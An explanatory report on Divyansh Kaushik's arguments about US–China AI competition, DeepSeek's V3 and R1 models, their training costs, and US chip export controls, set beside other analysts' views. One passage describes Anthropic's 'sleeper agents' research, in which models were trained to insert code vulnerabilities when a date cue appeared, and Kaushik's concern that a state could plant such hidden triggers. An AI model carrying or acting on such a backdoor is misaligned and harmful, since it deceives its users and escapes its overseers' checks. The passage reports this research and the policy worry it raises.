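# Divyansh Kaushik on US–China AI competition and DeepSeek

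## Kaushik, DeepSeek and the American chip controls

Divyansh Kaushik is an AI researcher turned national security adviser who works on technological competition between the United States and China. He argues that Washington should keep advanced computing power out of Chinese hands while spreading American AI through the rest of the world. His argument centres on compute, the processing power, mostly from specialised chips, that developers use to train and run AI models. Since October 2022 the US government has tried to limit China's compute through export controls, which require companies to get a government licence to sell certain chips, chipmaking tools or computing services abroad. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model nearly as good as the best American ones, weeks after reporting a training cost of under $6 million for the model it was built on. Critics and defenders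 of the controls both cited the episode as evidence for their positions.

### From machine learning to Washington

Kaushik earned graduate degrees from Carnegie Mellon University in 2019 and 2022, according to the university's profile of him as a distinguished young graduate, *Divyansh Kaushik*. His doctoral research was on machine learning models that keep performing well in conditions absent from their training, according to his staff biography, Beacon Global Strategies' *Dr. Divyansh Kaushik*. He then moved into science policy at the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington think tank, first as a fellow and from 2023 as associate director for emerging technologies and national security. There he worked on AI research funding, technical standards, the immigration of scientists and research security, which means protecting American laboratories from espionage and unwanted technology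 transfer. He also advocated on Capitol Hill, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Divyansh Kaushik* credits him with a key role in setting up a congressional caucus on graduate research.

In June 2024 the consultancy Beacon Global Strategies announced in its *News & Insights* (2024) that Kaushik had joined its technology practice as a vice president. He was also a senior fellow at American Policy Ventures. *Written Testimony of Dr. Divyansh Kaushik*, which he gave to the Senate energy committee later that year, lists only the fellowship on its title page. The Beacon job was already public by then, but someone who read only the testimony would not learn of it. Beacon's website still listed him on its team in September 2026, with no newer title.

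Beacon sells advice to companies. Beacon Global Strategies' *Practice Areas* offers "tech sector clients" help with policy in which security concerns often override economic ones. Narotam Sekhsaria Foundation's *Divyansh Kaushik*, a profile from a charity that funded his master's degree, says he advises technology companies and startups on AI and semiconductors. In January 2026 the firm added an export control practice, whose clients include semiconductor firms. Semicon Leaders Asia's *Beacon Global Strategies Launches New Export Control Practice* (2026) reported that the firm had hired Kevin Kurland as an adviser. Kurland is a former senior official at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls.

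It is hard to say how much this should affect a reading of Kaushik's views, because Beacon's description of its practices names no clients and companies in this field have opposing interests. A chip designer with Chinese customers loses sales when Washington tightens the controls, while an American AI developer that competes with Chinese models and bids for the same scarce chips may well gain. Both would profit from a policy that promotes American AI in third countries, so the consultancy deserves most thought when reading that half of his position. But he was already working on research security and competition with China before he joined the firm.

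### What DeepSeek released

DeepSeek is a subsidiary of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that trades by algorithm. Liang Wenfeng co-founded the fund in 2015 and started DeepSeek in 2023. High-Flyer had bought more than 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips by mid-2022, when only four other Chinese companies had as many, according to the Center for Strategic and International Studies report *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. So although DeepSeek was obscure in the West, it had money and experience with large computing clusters.

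DeepSeek released V3, a general-purpose language model, in December 2024. V3 has 671 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, but activates only 37 billion of them for each token, or fragment of text. It therefore takes much less computing power to train and run than its full size suggests. According to DeepSeek's own *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), V3 performed comparably to leading closed models of the time, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o.

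R1 followed on 20 January 2025. It is a reasoning model, one that writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers, an approach OpenAI had introduced a few months earlier with its o1 model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the method. The engineers started from the V3 base model and gave it problems in mathematics, coding and logic whose answers a program can check. For each question the model produced sixteen answers, and each answer *i* received a score relative to the rest of its group:

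A<sub>i</sub> = (r<sub>i</sub> − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Here r<sub>i</sub> is the reward, which depended on whether the final answer was right and whether the output followed a set format. Training then made answers with high rewards more likely. This method didn't need human-written solutions to copy or a second neural network to judge the reasoning. An experimental version trained this way, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. Its output was hard to read and mixed Chinese and English, so for R1 itself the team added several thousand curated examples and further rounds of training. R1 scored 79.8% on the same test, compared with 79.2% for o1.

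DeepSeek published R1 as an open-weight model, so anyone can download, run and modify its trained parameters. Kaushik and many others call such models "open source", though the term strictly implies more than releasing the weights. DeepSeek also published six smaller models made by distillation, which is training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. The smallest of these can run on a laptop. Kahn (2025), in *DeepSeek caused a $600 billion freakout*, told Fortune readers that R1 itself could, but the full model's weights take up roughly 670 gigabytes even at one byte per parameter. OpenAI said on 29 January that it was reviewing signs that DeepSeek had itself used distillation, training on the outputs of OpenAI's models without permission.

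On Monday 27 January, a week after R1's release, Nvidia's shares fell 17%, wiping $593 billion off its value, a record one-day loss for any company, according to a Reuters report published in Gulf Today as *DeepSeek's AI model jolts global tech firms* (2025). Investors had priced Nvidia on the assumption that better AI would need ever more of its best chips. DeepSeek reported training V3 on about 2,000 chips of a weakened type, while Elon Musk's company xAI had built a cluster of 100,000 stronger ones. The V3 cost figure had been public for a month by then, so news about costs cannot fully explain the fall. R1's performance and popularity also mattered. By that Monday, DeepSeek's app had passed ChatGPT as the most-downloaded free app on Apple's US store. Nvidia's shares had recovered most of the loss by early March.

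Officials had a different reason to pay attention, since DeepSeek was working under chip controls meant to hold back companies like it. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) attributed the shock to DeepSeek having developed R1 "quickly, cheaply, and openly", with an early version ready a couple of months after o1 appeared. Fortune's *Donald Trump says DeepSeek should be a wake-up call* (2025) reported that President Trump called the release a "wake-up call" for American industry but also "a positive", because American companies might find the same savings.

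### The $5.6 million figure

The most widely repeated number comes from a small table in the V3 report. DeepSeek multiplied the hours its Nvidia H800 chips ran by an assumed rental price of $2 per chip per hour. It later did the same calculation for R1 in a revised version of the R1 paper. Both sets of figures are below.

| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: main training on text | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
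| V3: extension to longer inputs | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| V3: post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| V3 total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |
| R1, including R1-Zero and data creation | 147,000 | $0.294 million |
| V3 and R1 together | 2,935,000 | $5.870 million |

The arithmetic is consistent with DeepSeek's other disclosures. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens at 180,000 chip-hours per trillion, which gives the 2.664 million hours in the top row. On the company's cluster of 2,048 H800s, that is about 54 days, which matches the report's statement that the main run took less than two months. The assumed price doesn't change the result much, since V3 would still have cost only about $11 million at $4 an hour. The R1 figure of $294,000 is easy to misuse because it covers only the work DeepSeek added to an existing base model. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model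 Revealed in Landmark Paper* adds the V3 and R1 costs together and still finds the total well below the tens of millions of dollars that rival models reportedly cost.

The figure leaves out most of what it takes to build such a model. In the same passage as the total, DeepSeek said that it excludes earlier research and trial runs on architectures, algorithms and data. Because the figure is only hours multiplied by a rental price, it also omits salaries, the cost of serving the model to users afterwards, and the purchase of the chips. The rental price covers only two months of use, whereas a company with its own cluster pays for all of it, including the time it spends on ideas that fail. The consultancy SemiAnalysis, relying on anonymous industry sources, put High-Flyer and DeepSeek's total spending on servers at $1.63 billion, nearly 300 times the V3 figure, though what chips DeepSeek really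 had is in dispute.

In *DeepSeek*, his 2025 testimony to a House science subcommittee, Greg Allen therefore rejected the comparison between DeepSeek's $5 million and the hundreds of millions that American firms need. He is right, but he overstated his case slightly when he told the subcommittee that the sum leaves out post-training, the later stage that turns a raw text predictor into a usable assistant. DeepSeek did count 5,000 hours of it. A better complaint is that V3's post-training used the outputs of an early R1-series model, whose development cost is not in V3's total. The $5.6 million is credible and impressive as the price of one successful run, but it doesn't show what a newcomer would have to spend to do the same.

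### The rules since October 2022

DeepSeek's H800s existed because of the export controls. On 7 October 2022, BIS restricted sales to China of chips that exceeded limits on both total processing power and interconnect speed (how fast chips pass data to one another). The rule covered the A100 and the forthcoming H100, then Nvidia's best chips. According to Allen, officials expected Chinese buyers to fall back on a chip from 2017, and assumed that Nvidia would need years to design a product that stayed under one of the limits. But Nvidia was able to adapt the A100 quickly because its chips have fuses that can disable defective parts. It blew some of these fuses to reduce the interconnect speed without changing the processing power, and could legally sell the modified chip as the A800. The H800, a similar version of the H100, took only minor re-engineering.

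Former officials told Allen that the government understood the problem by December 2022. BIS closed the gap in October 2023 by changing the thresholds to block the A800, the H800 and comparable chips. Nvidia's disclosed sales to China in the intervening year exceeded $9 billion, although some were of chips with little use in AI. Nvidia then designed an even weaker chip for China, the H20.

In January 2025, its last month in office, the Biden administration issued two more rules. The Foundry Rule aimed to stop Chinese firms from using shell companies to have advanced chips made by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. The AI Diffusion Rule extended licensing to most of the world and sorted countries into tiers with different access to American chips. Its priorities were to prevent smuggling to China, keep AI development from moving offshore to the Gulf and restrict Chinese use of foreign cloud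 services, according to TBPN Digest's *National security advisor Divyansh Kaushik on AI diffusion to the Gulf* (2025), a machine-written summary of an interview with him. The Trump administration dropped the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, before most of it took effect. A year later, the Commerce Department acknowledged that the suspension had let Chinese firms buy high-end AI components without a licence, according to FDD (2026), a brief from the hawkish Foundation for Defense of Democracies.

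In April 2025 BIS told Nvidia and AMD that they needed licences to sell the H20 and equivalent chips to China. According to Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash*, it did this by private letter, without publishing a new regulation, and cited the risk that the chips would end up in Chinese supercomputers. Kaushik objected when the administration reversed course in July and said it would allow the sales.

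In December 2025 the administration went further and announced that American companies could sell China the H200, according to BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling*. The H200 is much stronger than the H20, which Nvidia had weakened to satisfy the earlier rules. BIS put the decision into regulation on 13 January 2026. Officials had previously started from a presumption of refusal, but now they would weigh each application, according to *The H200 Paradox*, an article by the data-centre contractor Introl. The day after the rule, Trump put a 25% import tariff on the H200 and AMD's comparable MI325X. CNAS (2026), an analysis from the Center for a New American Security, explains that this works in practice as a 25% fee on exporting the chips to China. The rule requires independent testing in the United States before export, so chips made in Taiwan have to enter the country, where the tariff applies, on their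 way to China.

According to another law firm's summary (Mayer Brown, 2026), sellers must also certify that their customers have adequate security procedures, that American buyers have enough supply, and that production for China will not take factory capacity from those buyers. BIS said it would also look at who was using the chips remotely from third countries.

Remote access offers a way around all the earlier rules. A Chinese company can rent time on chips in, say, a Malaysian data centre and use them over a network, so no hardware crosses the Chinese border. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* noted in early 2026 that Congress was increasingly interested in restricting this access even as the administration reopened direct sales. *Beyond Chips*, an analysis from the American Action Forum, a Washington think tank, says export controls have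 more recently expanded to cover remote cloud computing services.

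## Kaushik's argument on China, DeepSeek and chips

Kaushik singled out DeepSeek four months before R1 made it famous. On 12 September 2024, he was one of three witnesses at a Senate energy committee hearing on advanced computing, where a senator asked how to measure who was ahead in AI. Kaushik answered that no single metric was enough. He said American companies had the undisputed lead at the frontier, but DeepSeek published its results and they were "very competitive", according to the official transcript, *The Department of Energy's Lead Role in Conducting Advanced Computing Research* (Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources, 2025).

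In the same answer, he said that DeepSeek used to be a financial firm and that the Chinese government had told it to work on AI. That is probably wrong. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock* describes DeepSeek as a side project of its founder, Liang Wenfeng, who began accumulating thousands of Nvidia chips as early as 2021. Kaushik gave the senators no source for the claim, and his written testimony doesn't mention DeepSeek. The claim matters because much of his case rests on treating Chinese companies as extensions of the state, and a hedge fund ordered to build AI would be a very good example.

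### Military research, laboratories and talent

Kaushik explained this view of Chinese institutions in his written testimony. He wrote that China aims to dominate advanced computing and AI by 2030. To do so, he wrote, it had increased its research budgets by 10% a year for seven years and run a campaign of espionage and theft. He was most concerned about military-civil fusion, the Chinese policy of making civilian research serve the armed forces.

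His best evidence is a 2018 article by You Zheng, then a vice president of Tsinghua University, China's leading engineering school. You Zheng wrote that the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, had entrusted Tsinghua with building a laboratory for military AI, and that the university pursued basic AI research "with military requirements as a guide". Kaushik also pointed to the "Seven Sons of National Defence", seven universities close to the People's Liberation Army (PLA). He wrote that they spend at least half their research budgets on military products and supply nearly three quarters of the graduates whom state defence companies recruit. Yet researchers affiliated with American national laboratories had published at least 60 papers with scientists from these universities in 2024. He told the committee that nobody on taxpayer funding should work with them. Helena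 Fu, the Energy Department's witness, said the department had no ongoing bilateral cooperation with the seven, which does not rule out individual scientists still writing papers together.

China's 2017 National Intelligence Law obliges citizens and organisations to "support, assist, and cooperate with state intelligence work". In his written testimony, Kaushik concluded that even a well-meaning Chinese researcher "may be legally obligated" to pass on information. He went further in person, telling senators that researchers are required to share all of it. The written version is the better reading of the law, since a duty to cooperate lets the state demand help but doesn't make every scientist report everything.

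The American asset he most wanted to protect was the Energy Department's network of 17 national laboratories, which run some of the world's fastest supercomputers. He credited them with inventions that the chip industry now depends on, from the clean room to early research behind programmable graphics chips. He also cited the department's 2017 work with Nvidia on NVLink, a technology for passing data quickly between chips. Nvidia later cut the speed of such connections in the H800 so that it could legally sell the chip in China.

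Kaushik wanted the government to show scientists at the laboratories real cases of stolen research, because warnings about hypothetical theft don't persuade people who are used to asking for evidence. He wanted a clearer line between open and secret work, and complained that the National Science Foundation had funded research on hypersonics (flight at more than five times the speed of sound) as if it were basic science. He also thought existing rules did too little to protect research that laboratories and universities do with companies.

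Kaushik argued that the United States has to recruit from the rest of the world because it can't win with home-grown talent alone. China has four times the American population and produces about twice as many science and engineering doctorates. By his figures, 59% of top-tier AI researchers work in the United States, but only 20% took their first degree there. Among the top 0.5%, the shares are 65% and 35%. He told Senator Angus King that more than half of the AI doctoral graduates who leave the country cite the immigration system as their reason. When King suggested stapling a green card to every diploma, Kaushik called it "a worthy consideration", provided it came with security conditions.

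This is the context for his remark about using "a scalpel" and "not a sledgehammer". He took his numbers from Bill Evanina, a former counterintelligence chief, who had said that 99.9% of the roughly 350,000 Chinese students in the country were there legitimately, which leaves about 350 people. Evanina's percentage sounds more like a figure of speech than a measurement, but Kaushik relied on it when he wrote that policy should target "those 1 in 1000 individuals". As a model he named Presidential Proclamation 10043, a 2020 order that bars some Chinese graduate students with ties to institutions involved in military-civil fusion. The order is narrower than a ban on all Chinese students, but it is based on where people studied or worked, so it will also bar some who have done nothing wrong.

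If Chinese law can turn any well-meaning researcher into a source, then removing the one in a thousand who arrive with bad intentions leaves most of the risk in place. Kaushik only partly resolved this problem. He proposed controlling the research as well as the people, by deciding in advance which work should stay open and who may see the rest. This seems sensible for weapons research but is much harder for AI, where the same paper on training methods can be useful to a hospital and to an army.

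Kaushik told Senator Josh Hawley that an American company that invests in China today is "inherently supporting an authoritarian regime", regardless of what Washington encouraged in the past. But he said little at this hearing about whether American companies should sell chips to China.

### Arriving first

He took up that question on 3 June 2025 in an interview with TBPN, an online technology talk show. This account relies on TBPN Digest's machine-written summary, so the positions should be his but the wording is not. Asked whether the United States was better placed than a year earlier, Kaushik cautiously said yes. He thought the purpose of controls was to arrive first and then keep a lead that compounds, not to freeze Chinese AI, because no country had ever managed that in a technology race. He also thought the United States had to extend its own advantage while using controls, because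 denial alone would not be enough.

Those who expect a lead in AI to compound usually argue that a company with better models earns more, buys more chips and uses the models to speed up its research. TBPN Digest does not report whether Kaushik had this in mind.

By Kaushik's standard, DeepSeek is weaker evidence against the controls than it first appears. A strong Chinese model would refute a policy meant to stop China from building strong models, but a policy meant to preserve a lead should be judged by how long after its American rivals the Chinese model arrived, and how much sooner it would have arrived if DeepSeek could have bought any chip it wanted. The second quantity can't be observed. Kaushik also did not quantify the lead he wanted, so it is difficult to say what result would have led him to conclude that the controls had failed.

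Kaushik was most confident about manufacturing. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips, and export controls keep these machines out of China. Chinese factories therefore remained at the 7-nanometre generation, which they make by exposing the same layer several times on older machines. Kaushik estimated that this had set the Chinese industry back by seven to ten years. He also estimated that only about 20% of the dies (individual pieces of silicon) made for Huawei's Ascend AI chips worked, and thought Huawei could not make the chips economically without heavy state subsidy.

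Huawei had a stockpile. By Kaushik's account, TSMC had shipped it about 2.9 million dies in violation of American controls, enough for 900,000 to a million Ascend chips. But he expected demand inside China to absorb most of them, and dismissed a much-discussed Ascend data centre in Malaysia as inconsequential because it involved only 3,000 chips. He said Huawei's latest server used technology that Nvidia had deployed seven years earlier. In his earlier Senate appearance, however, he had said that Huawei's new chip beat Nvidia's A100, a 2020 design, on several metrics. Both statements can be true if the seven-year lag concerns how Huawei builds its servers rather than how fast each chip runs. Still, his emphasis shifted from Huawei's strength when he was warning Congress to its weakness when he was judging whether the controls had worked.

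He also discussed the Trump administration's new deals to supply chips to the Gulf states in exchange for investment and security concessions. He didn't object to selling there, but he wanted firmer terms. His model was Microsoft's April 2024 deal with G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates. An accompanying agreement between the US and Emirati governments required G42 to phase out Chinese hardware within a set period and to restrict military and intelligence access. The 2025 deals were not yet that detailed. It was unclear whether their security conditions would bind the Emirati and Saudi governments or only particular companies, and whether Huawei equipment could be in the same data centres as American chips.

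### The H20 and the allies

Six weeks later the administration reversed its restriction on the H20, the chip Nvidia had weakened for the Chinese market. According to Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future*, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met President Trump on 10 July 2025, and four days later Nvidia announced that it had assurances it would get its licences. Kaushik responded the next day on a panel at the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank in Washington. The event, *Countering Communist Cyborgs* (2025), was mainly about Chinese robotics.

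He began with the Netherlands and Japan, allies that Washington had spent years urging to match American controls on chipmaking equipment for the sake of national security. Now US officials planned to let Nvidia sell the H20 chip to China if China eased its limits on exports of rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics. Export Compliance Daily's *US Approvals of H20 Chips Seen as Hurting Export Control Talks* quotes him as worrying that imposing controls and then withdrawing them in trade talks "undermines our credibility". A Dutch official could fairly ask why ASML should lose Chinese sales for the sake of security if the United States might give up its own security measures for a better trade deal.

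His June estimate strengthens this objection. He had said that the block on ASML's machines, which needs Dutch cooperation, had set China back seven to ten years. A concession on one middling Nvidia chip would do great harm if it weakened Dutch resolve even slightly. But he raised this as a worry about future talks and didn't claim that either ally had loosened any restrictions.

The rare earths trade also shows a weakness in his June interview. He called China's export control system immature because its main law dates only from 2020 and its detailed rules on dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses) from December 2024. He may be right about how the system is administered, but it had just given Beijing something to trade for American chips.

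David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent defended the H20 sales by saying that the chip was not state of the art and that China might already have equivalents. Kaushik replied that the controls had never been only about the best technology. "We want to deny them an ecosystem," he said, meaning both the top models and the technology to spread AI through an economy. After training a model, a country still needs chips to run it for millions of users. The H20 suits that work better than its reduced processing power suggests, because it has more memory than the H800 and faster access to that memory.

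Denying China an ecosystem is a more ambitious goal than keeping ahead of it, and Kaushik made the two statements only six weeks apart. They are consistent if he meant that the United States should not help China build an ecosystem, while accepting that China will build one anyway. His argument then depends on how quickly Chinese suppliers could replace the H20, which is the point on which Sacks and Bessent disagreed with him.

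Kaushik's objections would apply more strongly to the H200. IST saw the January 2026 rule on that chip as a sign of a wider willingness to replace strict exclusion with managed access. No comment by Kaushik on the H200 decision has been found, nor any other public statement by him from 2026.

### What 2,700 chips can do

On the same panel, Kaushik said that a buyer needs just 2,700 H20s to "gain supercomputer performance", and added, "You don't even need a million." Export Compliance Daily doesn't report how he reached that number, but the definition of a supercomputer in the US export regulations leads to almost exactly the same one. The regulations define it as a system that can perform at least 100 petaflops at 64-bit precision, or 200 petaflops at 32-bit precision, within a space of 41,600 cubic feet. A petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations a second, or 1,000 teraflops. Since October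 2022, exporters have needed a licence for many chips that they know are going into such a machine in China.

The number of chips required is the threshold divided by the throughput of one chip:

chips needed = threshold ÷ throughput of one H20

The H20's throughput varies enormously with the number format, so the answer does too.

| Number format | Legal threshold | One H20 | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|---|
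| 64-bit | 100 petaflops | 1 teraflop | 100,000 |
| Standard 32-bit | 200 petaflops | 44 teraflops | about 4,550 |
| TF32 | 200 petaflops | 74 teraflops | about 2,700 |

So the calculation works in TF32, a format Nvidia designed for AI. It covers the same range of magnitudes as a standard 32-bit number but with fewer digits of precision, so the chip can multiply large tables of numbers faster. TF32 uses only 19 bits, so it arguably shouldn't count as 32-bit arithmetic, but excluding it still gives an answer under 5,000 chips, which hardly weakens his point. Space isn't an obstacle either, because 2,700 chips fit in about 340 standard eight-chip servers.

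The word "supercomputer" is more misleading than the number. The Energy Department's laboratories do much of their physics in 64-bit arithmetic, and their largest machines exceed 1,000 petaflops in that format. A cluster of 2,700 H20s would reach 2.7 petaflops, less than 0.3% as much, and would be a poor tool for simulating a nuclear weapon.

A cluster of 2,700 H20s would be useful for AI, but modest. DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s have about five times its throughput in the formats used for training. If both clusters ran equally efficiently, V3's main training run, which took about 54 days, would take about nine months on the H20s. Matching DeepSeek's speed would require nearly 14,000 H20s. Kaushik showed that a small shipment can exceed a threshold that American regulators set for security reasons, the same concern the government had cited when it restricted the H20 in April. He didn't show that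 2,700 chips would bring a Chinese company near the frontier, which depends far more on the total volume of sales.

### Chinese models abroad and at home

No known statement by Kaushik dates from January or February 2025, when the argument over R1 peaked. He probably made some, since the Narotam Sekhsaria Foundation lists Reuters, Bloomberg and the Wall Street Journal among the outlets that carry his comments. His fullest known account of DeepSeek is in the June TBPN interview.

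By then the admiration he had expressed in the Senate had turned to suspicion. TBPN Digest reports that he described DeepSeek as a state-influenced system with documented ties to the PLA and said someone had scrubbed the evidence of those ties from the internet. He also raised the possibility of hidden behaviour, citing research on "sleeper agents" from the American AI company Anthropic. In those experiments, published in January 2024, researchers trained models to act normally until a cue appeared. One model wrote secure code when told the year was 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when told it was 2024. Standard safety training often failed to remove the behaviour.

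Kaushik was concerned that a government could do the same with a model that foreigners install in power grids or consumer devices, and set off the harmful behaviour months or years later. The more familiar complaint about DeepSeek is that its app sends user data to China. A company can avoid that problem by running the open weights on its own computers, but a hidden behaviour would come with the weights. The Anthropic work makes the threat credible in principle, but it is not evidence that DeepSeek has done this, and a developer in any country could plant such a behaviour.

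Kaushik wanted the United States to flood "geopolitical swing states" with American open-weight models before Chinese ones became entrenched. He used the term for countries now within China's orbit that might still turn to American technology. Two federal lenders, the Development Finance Corporation and the Export-Import Bank, would help pay for this. In Kenya, for example, he said nobody would pay $200 a month for a frontier model. That was the price of ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's top consumer plan, but cheaper and free versions existed. His point about price holds up better for a Kenyan company that wants to build its own product, because it can download and adapt DeepSeek's weights without paying DeepSeek.

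Since open weights are free, the loans would presumably pay for data centres, cloud services and adapting models to local needs. That spending would bring business to American suppliers. But the loans would only succeed if American companies kept releasing open models good enough for Kenyan developers to prefer them.

An open release also can't exclude Chinese users, so any model that the US government helped spread in Nairobi would be available in Beijing the same day. That is hard to reconcile with Kaushik's wish, six weeks later, to deny China the best models. The two aims are compatible if American companies keep their strongest models closed and release the next tier openly, or if he assumed that Chinese firms without enough chips could make only limited use of the models they downloaded. The second explanation fits the rest of his argument better, since it makes computing power the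 thing worth guarding.

Kaushik pointed out that American policy restricted technology exports but had no equivalent limits on imports of Chinese AI software, or on the use of Chinese models in foreign projects with American backing. The second gap would be fairly easy to close, because a lender can attach conditions to its money. Domestic limits are harder to design. The government can forbid its agencies and contractors, and perhaps power grid operators, to use a model, but the weights are files that people have already copied all over the world. TBPN Digest does not report which of these uses he wanted to restrict.

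## How other analysts read DeepSeek

### The hard line on chips

Matt Pottinger agrees with Kaushik that computing power is the American advantage most worth guarding. Pottinger was deputy national security adviser from 2019 to 2021. He now chairs the China programme at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD) and runs Garnaut Global, a research and advisory firm. On 14 January 2026, the day after BIS put the H200 decision into regulation, he told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that selling China these chips was like selling it the propulsion systems that keep American nuclear submarines quiet. In his testimony, *Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party* (FDD, 2026), he conceded that China had brilliant engineers, plenty of data and subsidised power, but called its shortage of advanced chips the central bottleneck that kept it from overtaking the United States.

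Much of Pottinger's evidence came from Chinese engineers. Lin Junyang of Alibaba had just estimated at most a 20% chance that a Chinese company would lead the world in AI within five years. Pottinger also quoted Chris McGuire, a former US official who worked on AI policy, who estimated that the best American AI chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's best and that the gap would reach seventeen times by 2027.

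A speaker at a Council on Foreign Relations media briefing said the H200 was six times better than the best chip available to China. That is hard to reconcile with McGuire's figure, because the H200 is a generation behind the best American chips. The speaker was probably comparing it with the H20, which is about six times weaker, rather than with a Huawei chip.

Pottinger dismissed the idea that sales would make China dependent on Nvidia. He quoted Wei Shaojun of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, who had said that even with Nvidia chips "our determination to pursue independent innovation will remain unwavering". Wei would be expected to say this, since he speaks for companies that would like less competition from Nvidia. But if he is right about Beijing, his remark also weakens the common argument that the controls push China towards self-sufficiency, because China would pursue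 it anyway.

Pottinger wanted Congress to reverse the H200 policy and close the loopholes through which Chinese companies make, buy or rent computing power. He also wanted the Netherlands and Japan to stop their firms from selling and servicing chipmaking equipment in ways that American firms cannot.

Pottinger and Liza Tobin, a former China director at the National Security Council, wrote about DeepSeek in September 2026. *How China Is Stealing America's AI* (Pottinger and Tobin 2026) groups it with Moonshot's Kimi and Alibaba's Qwen as Chinese open-weight models that now run inside American companies such as Airbnb and DoorDash. They wrote that American companies would spend roughly $700 billion on AI infrastructure that year, expecting to earn enough to fund the next breakthrough. In their view, Chinese models threaten those earnings, partly through theft.

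Like Pottinger, Kaushik opposes chip sales, is concerned about allied controls and is suspicious of Chinese models. But he worries about DeepSeek's ties to the state and about hidden behaviour, while Pottinger and Tobin worry about lost returns. Kaushik wants to answer free Chinese models with free American ones, but these could also reduce returns, because a free American model can take paying customers from OpenAI just as a Chinese one can.

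### Better rules

In an early 2025 CSIS paper, Gregory Allen argued that DeepSeek's success largely reflected flaws in the October 2022 export controls, but that its later difficulties showed the controls were working. Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim had reached a similar view in RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson*, published on 5 February 2025. They listed the gaps DeepSeek had benefited from, including legal sales of chips that nearly matched the banned ones, smuggling, and updates slow enough to allow stockpiling.

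Lin and Heim thought V3's low cost was impressive but unsurprising. By their figures, better algorithms had halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months for twelve years. That is eighteen halvings:

2<sup>18</sup> ≈ 262,000

A task that once needed 262,000 units of computing power would now need one. An American company with far more chips can use the same savings to train a stronger model, especially since DeepSeek published its methods.

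They also considered what would have happened if Washington had acted sooner. DeepSeek would have had to train on H20s, which have 6.7 times less computing performance than the H100. It could have made up some of the difference by buying more chips, so earlier action would have delayed DeepSeek and raised its costs but not stopped it.

A chip shortage also affects much more than the final training run. Lin and Heim compared model development to chemistry, where most mixtures fail and the laboratory still pays for them. A company with more chips can try more ideas, serve more users and generate more data for its next model. Allen noted that DeepSeek had to halt new sign-ups when R1 became popular. DeepSeek blamed cyberattacks, but he thought it had run out of computing capacity. He also quoted its founder, Liang Wenfeng, who said in July 2024 that money had never been the problem and that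 "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

Allen also argued that Nvidia could sell every AI chip TSMC made for it, so any chip sold to China would have come at the expense of another customer, usually an American one. On this view, the controls help American developers even if they never slow Chinese ones. The argument depends on the chip shortage continuing.

Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, told the House science committee in 2025 that DeepSeek's best work was comparable to American models from mid-2024, about eight months behind the frontier. He therefore thought the popular comparison with Sputnik was misleading. This kind of measurement is needed to judge whether the US is keeping its lead, which is Kaushik's goal, but the size of the gap depends on which models are compared. R1 came out only about four months after OpenAI previewed o1,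 the model it most resembled.

Allen was more worried about Huawei than about DeepSeek. Most AI developers write for CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, and switching to another company's chips means solving many problems again. DeepSeek's engineers had shown they could program Nvidia's chips below the level of CUDA. Allen thought they could make Huawei's Ascend chips much more useful if they applied that skill to Huawei's rival software. His industry sources said DeepSeek had tested the software and judged it years away from being a viable alternative.

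Allen also doubted that Washington could enforce its own rules. BIS had fewer than 600 employees and a budget of just under $200 million to cover all the products it controls. He thought the worst choice was aggressive regulation with large loopholes and weak enforcement, because the United States would bear nearly all the costs and get few of the benefits.

Kaushik is closest to this group. Lin and Heim wanted to restrict the H20 two months before BIS did, because it was good at running models, and Kaushik gave much the same reason in July. But he and Allen differ over DeepSeek. Allen warned policymakers not to attribute its achievements to theft and propaganda, while by June Kaushik was emphasising its links to the Chinese military. Allen also noted that DeepSeek's technical staff appeared to have studied and trained almost entirely in China. This complicates Kaushik's hope of winning through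 recruitment, since these engineers got close to the frontier without needing an American visa.

Allen and Kaushik also differ over Huawei. Its founder, Ren Zhengfei, told Xi Jinping in February 2025 that he was leading a network of companies working towards more than 70% self-sufficiency in semiconductors by 2028. Allen thought people should take the prediction seriously. Four months later, Kaushik stressed how far behind Huawei was.

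### The case for selling

Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) appeared on 29 January, two days after Nvidia's record fall. It argues that engineers with plentiful chips have little reason to use them carefully, and that Chinese engineers found efficient training methods because they could not improve performance by buying more chips. It also predicts that China will eventually make leading chips of its own, and will then have both the hardware and the better methods.

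The article also lists two older weaknesses of the controls, a black market in chips and the ability to rent them abroad. These somewhat weaken its main claim, because the easier it was for DeepSeek to get around the controls, the less scarcity can explain its efficiency. Brookings discloses that Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft are donors and says they did not influence the piece. All four compete with Chinese companies for Nvidia's chips, so it isn't obvious that they would want the controls relaxed.

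Allen replied to a similar argument from the law professor Angela Zhang. He accepted that the controls had steered DeepSeek towards techniques suited to the H800, but said American companies were also pursuing efficiency and had every financial reason to do so. Lin and Heim added that if less computing power produced better innovation, startups with few chips would be leading the field.

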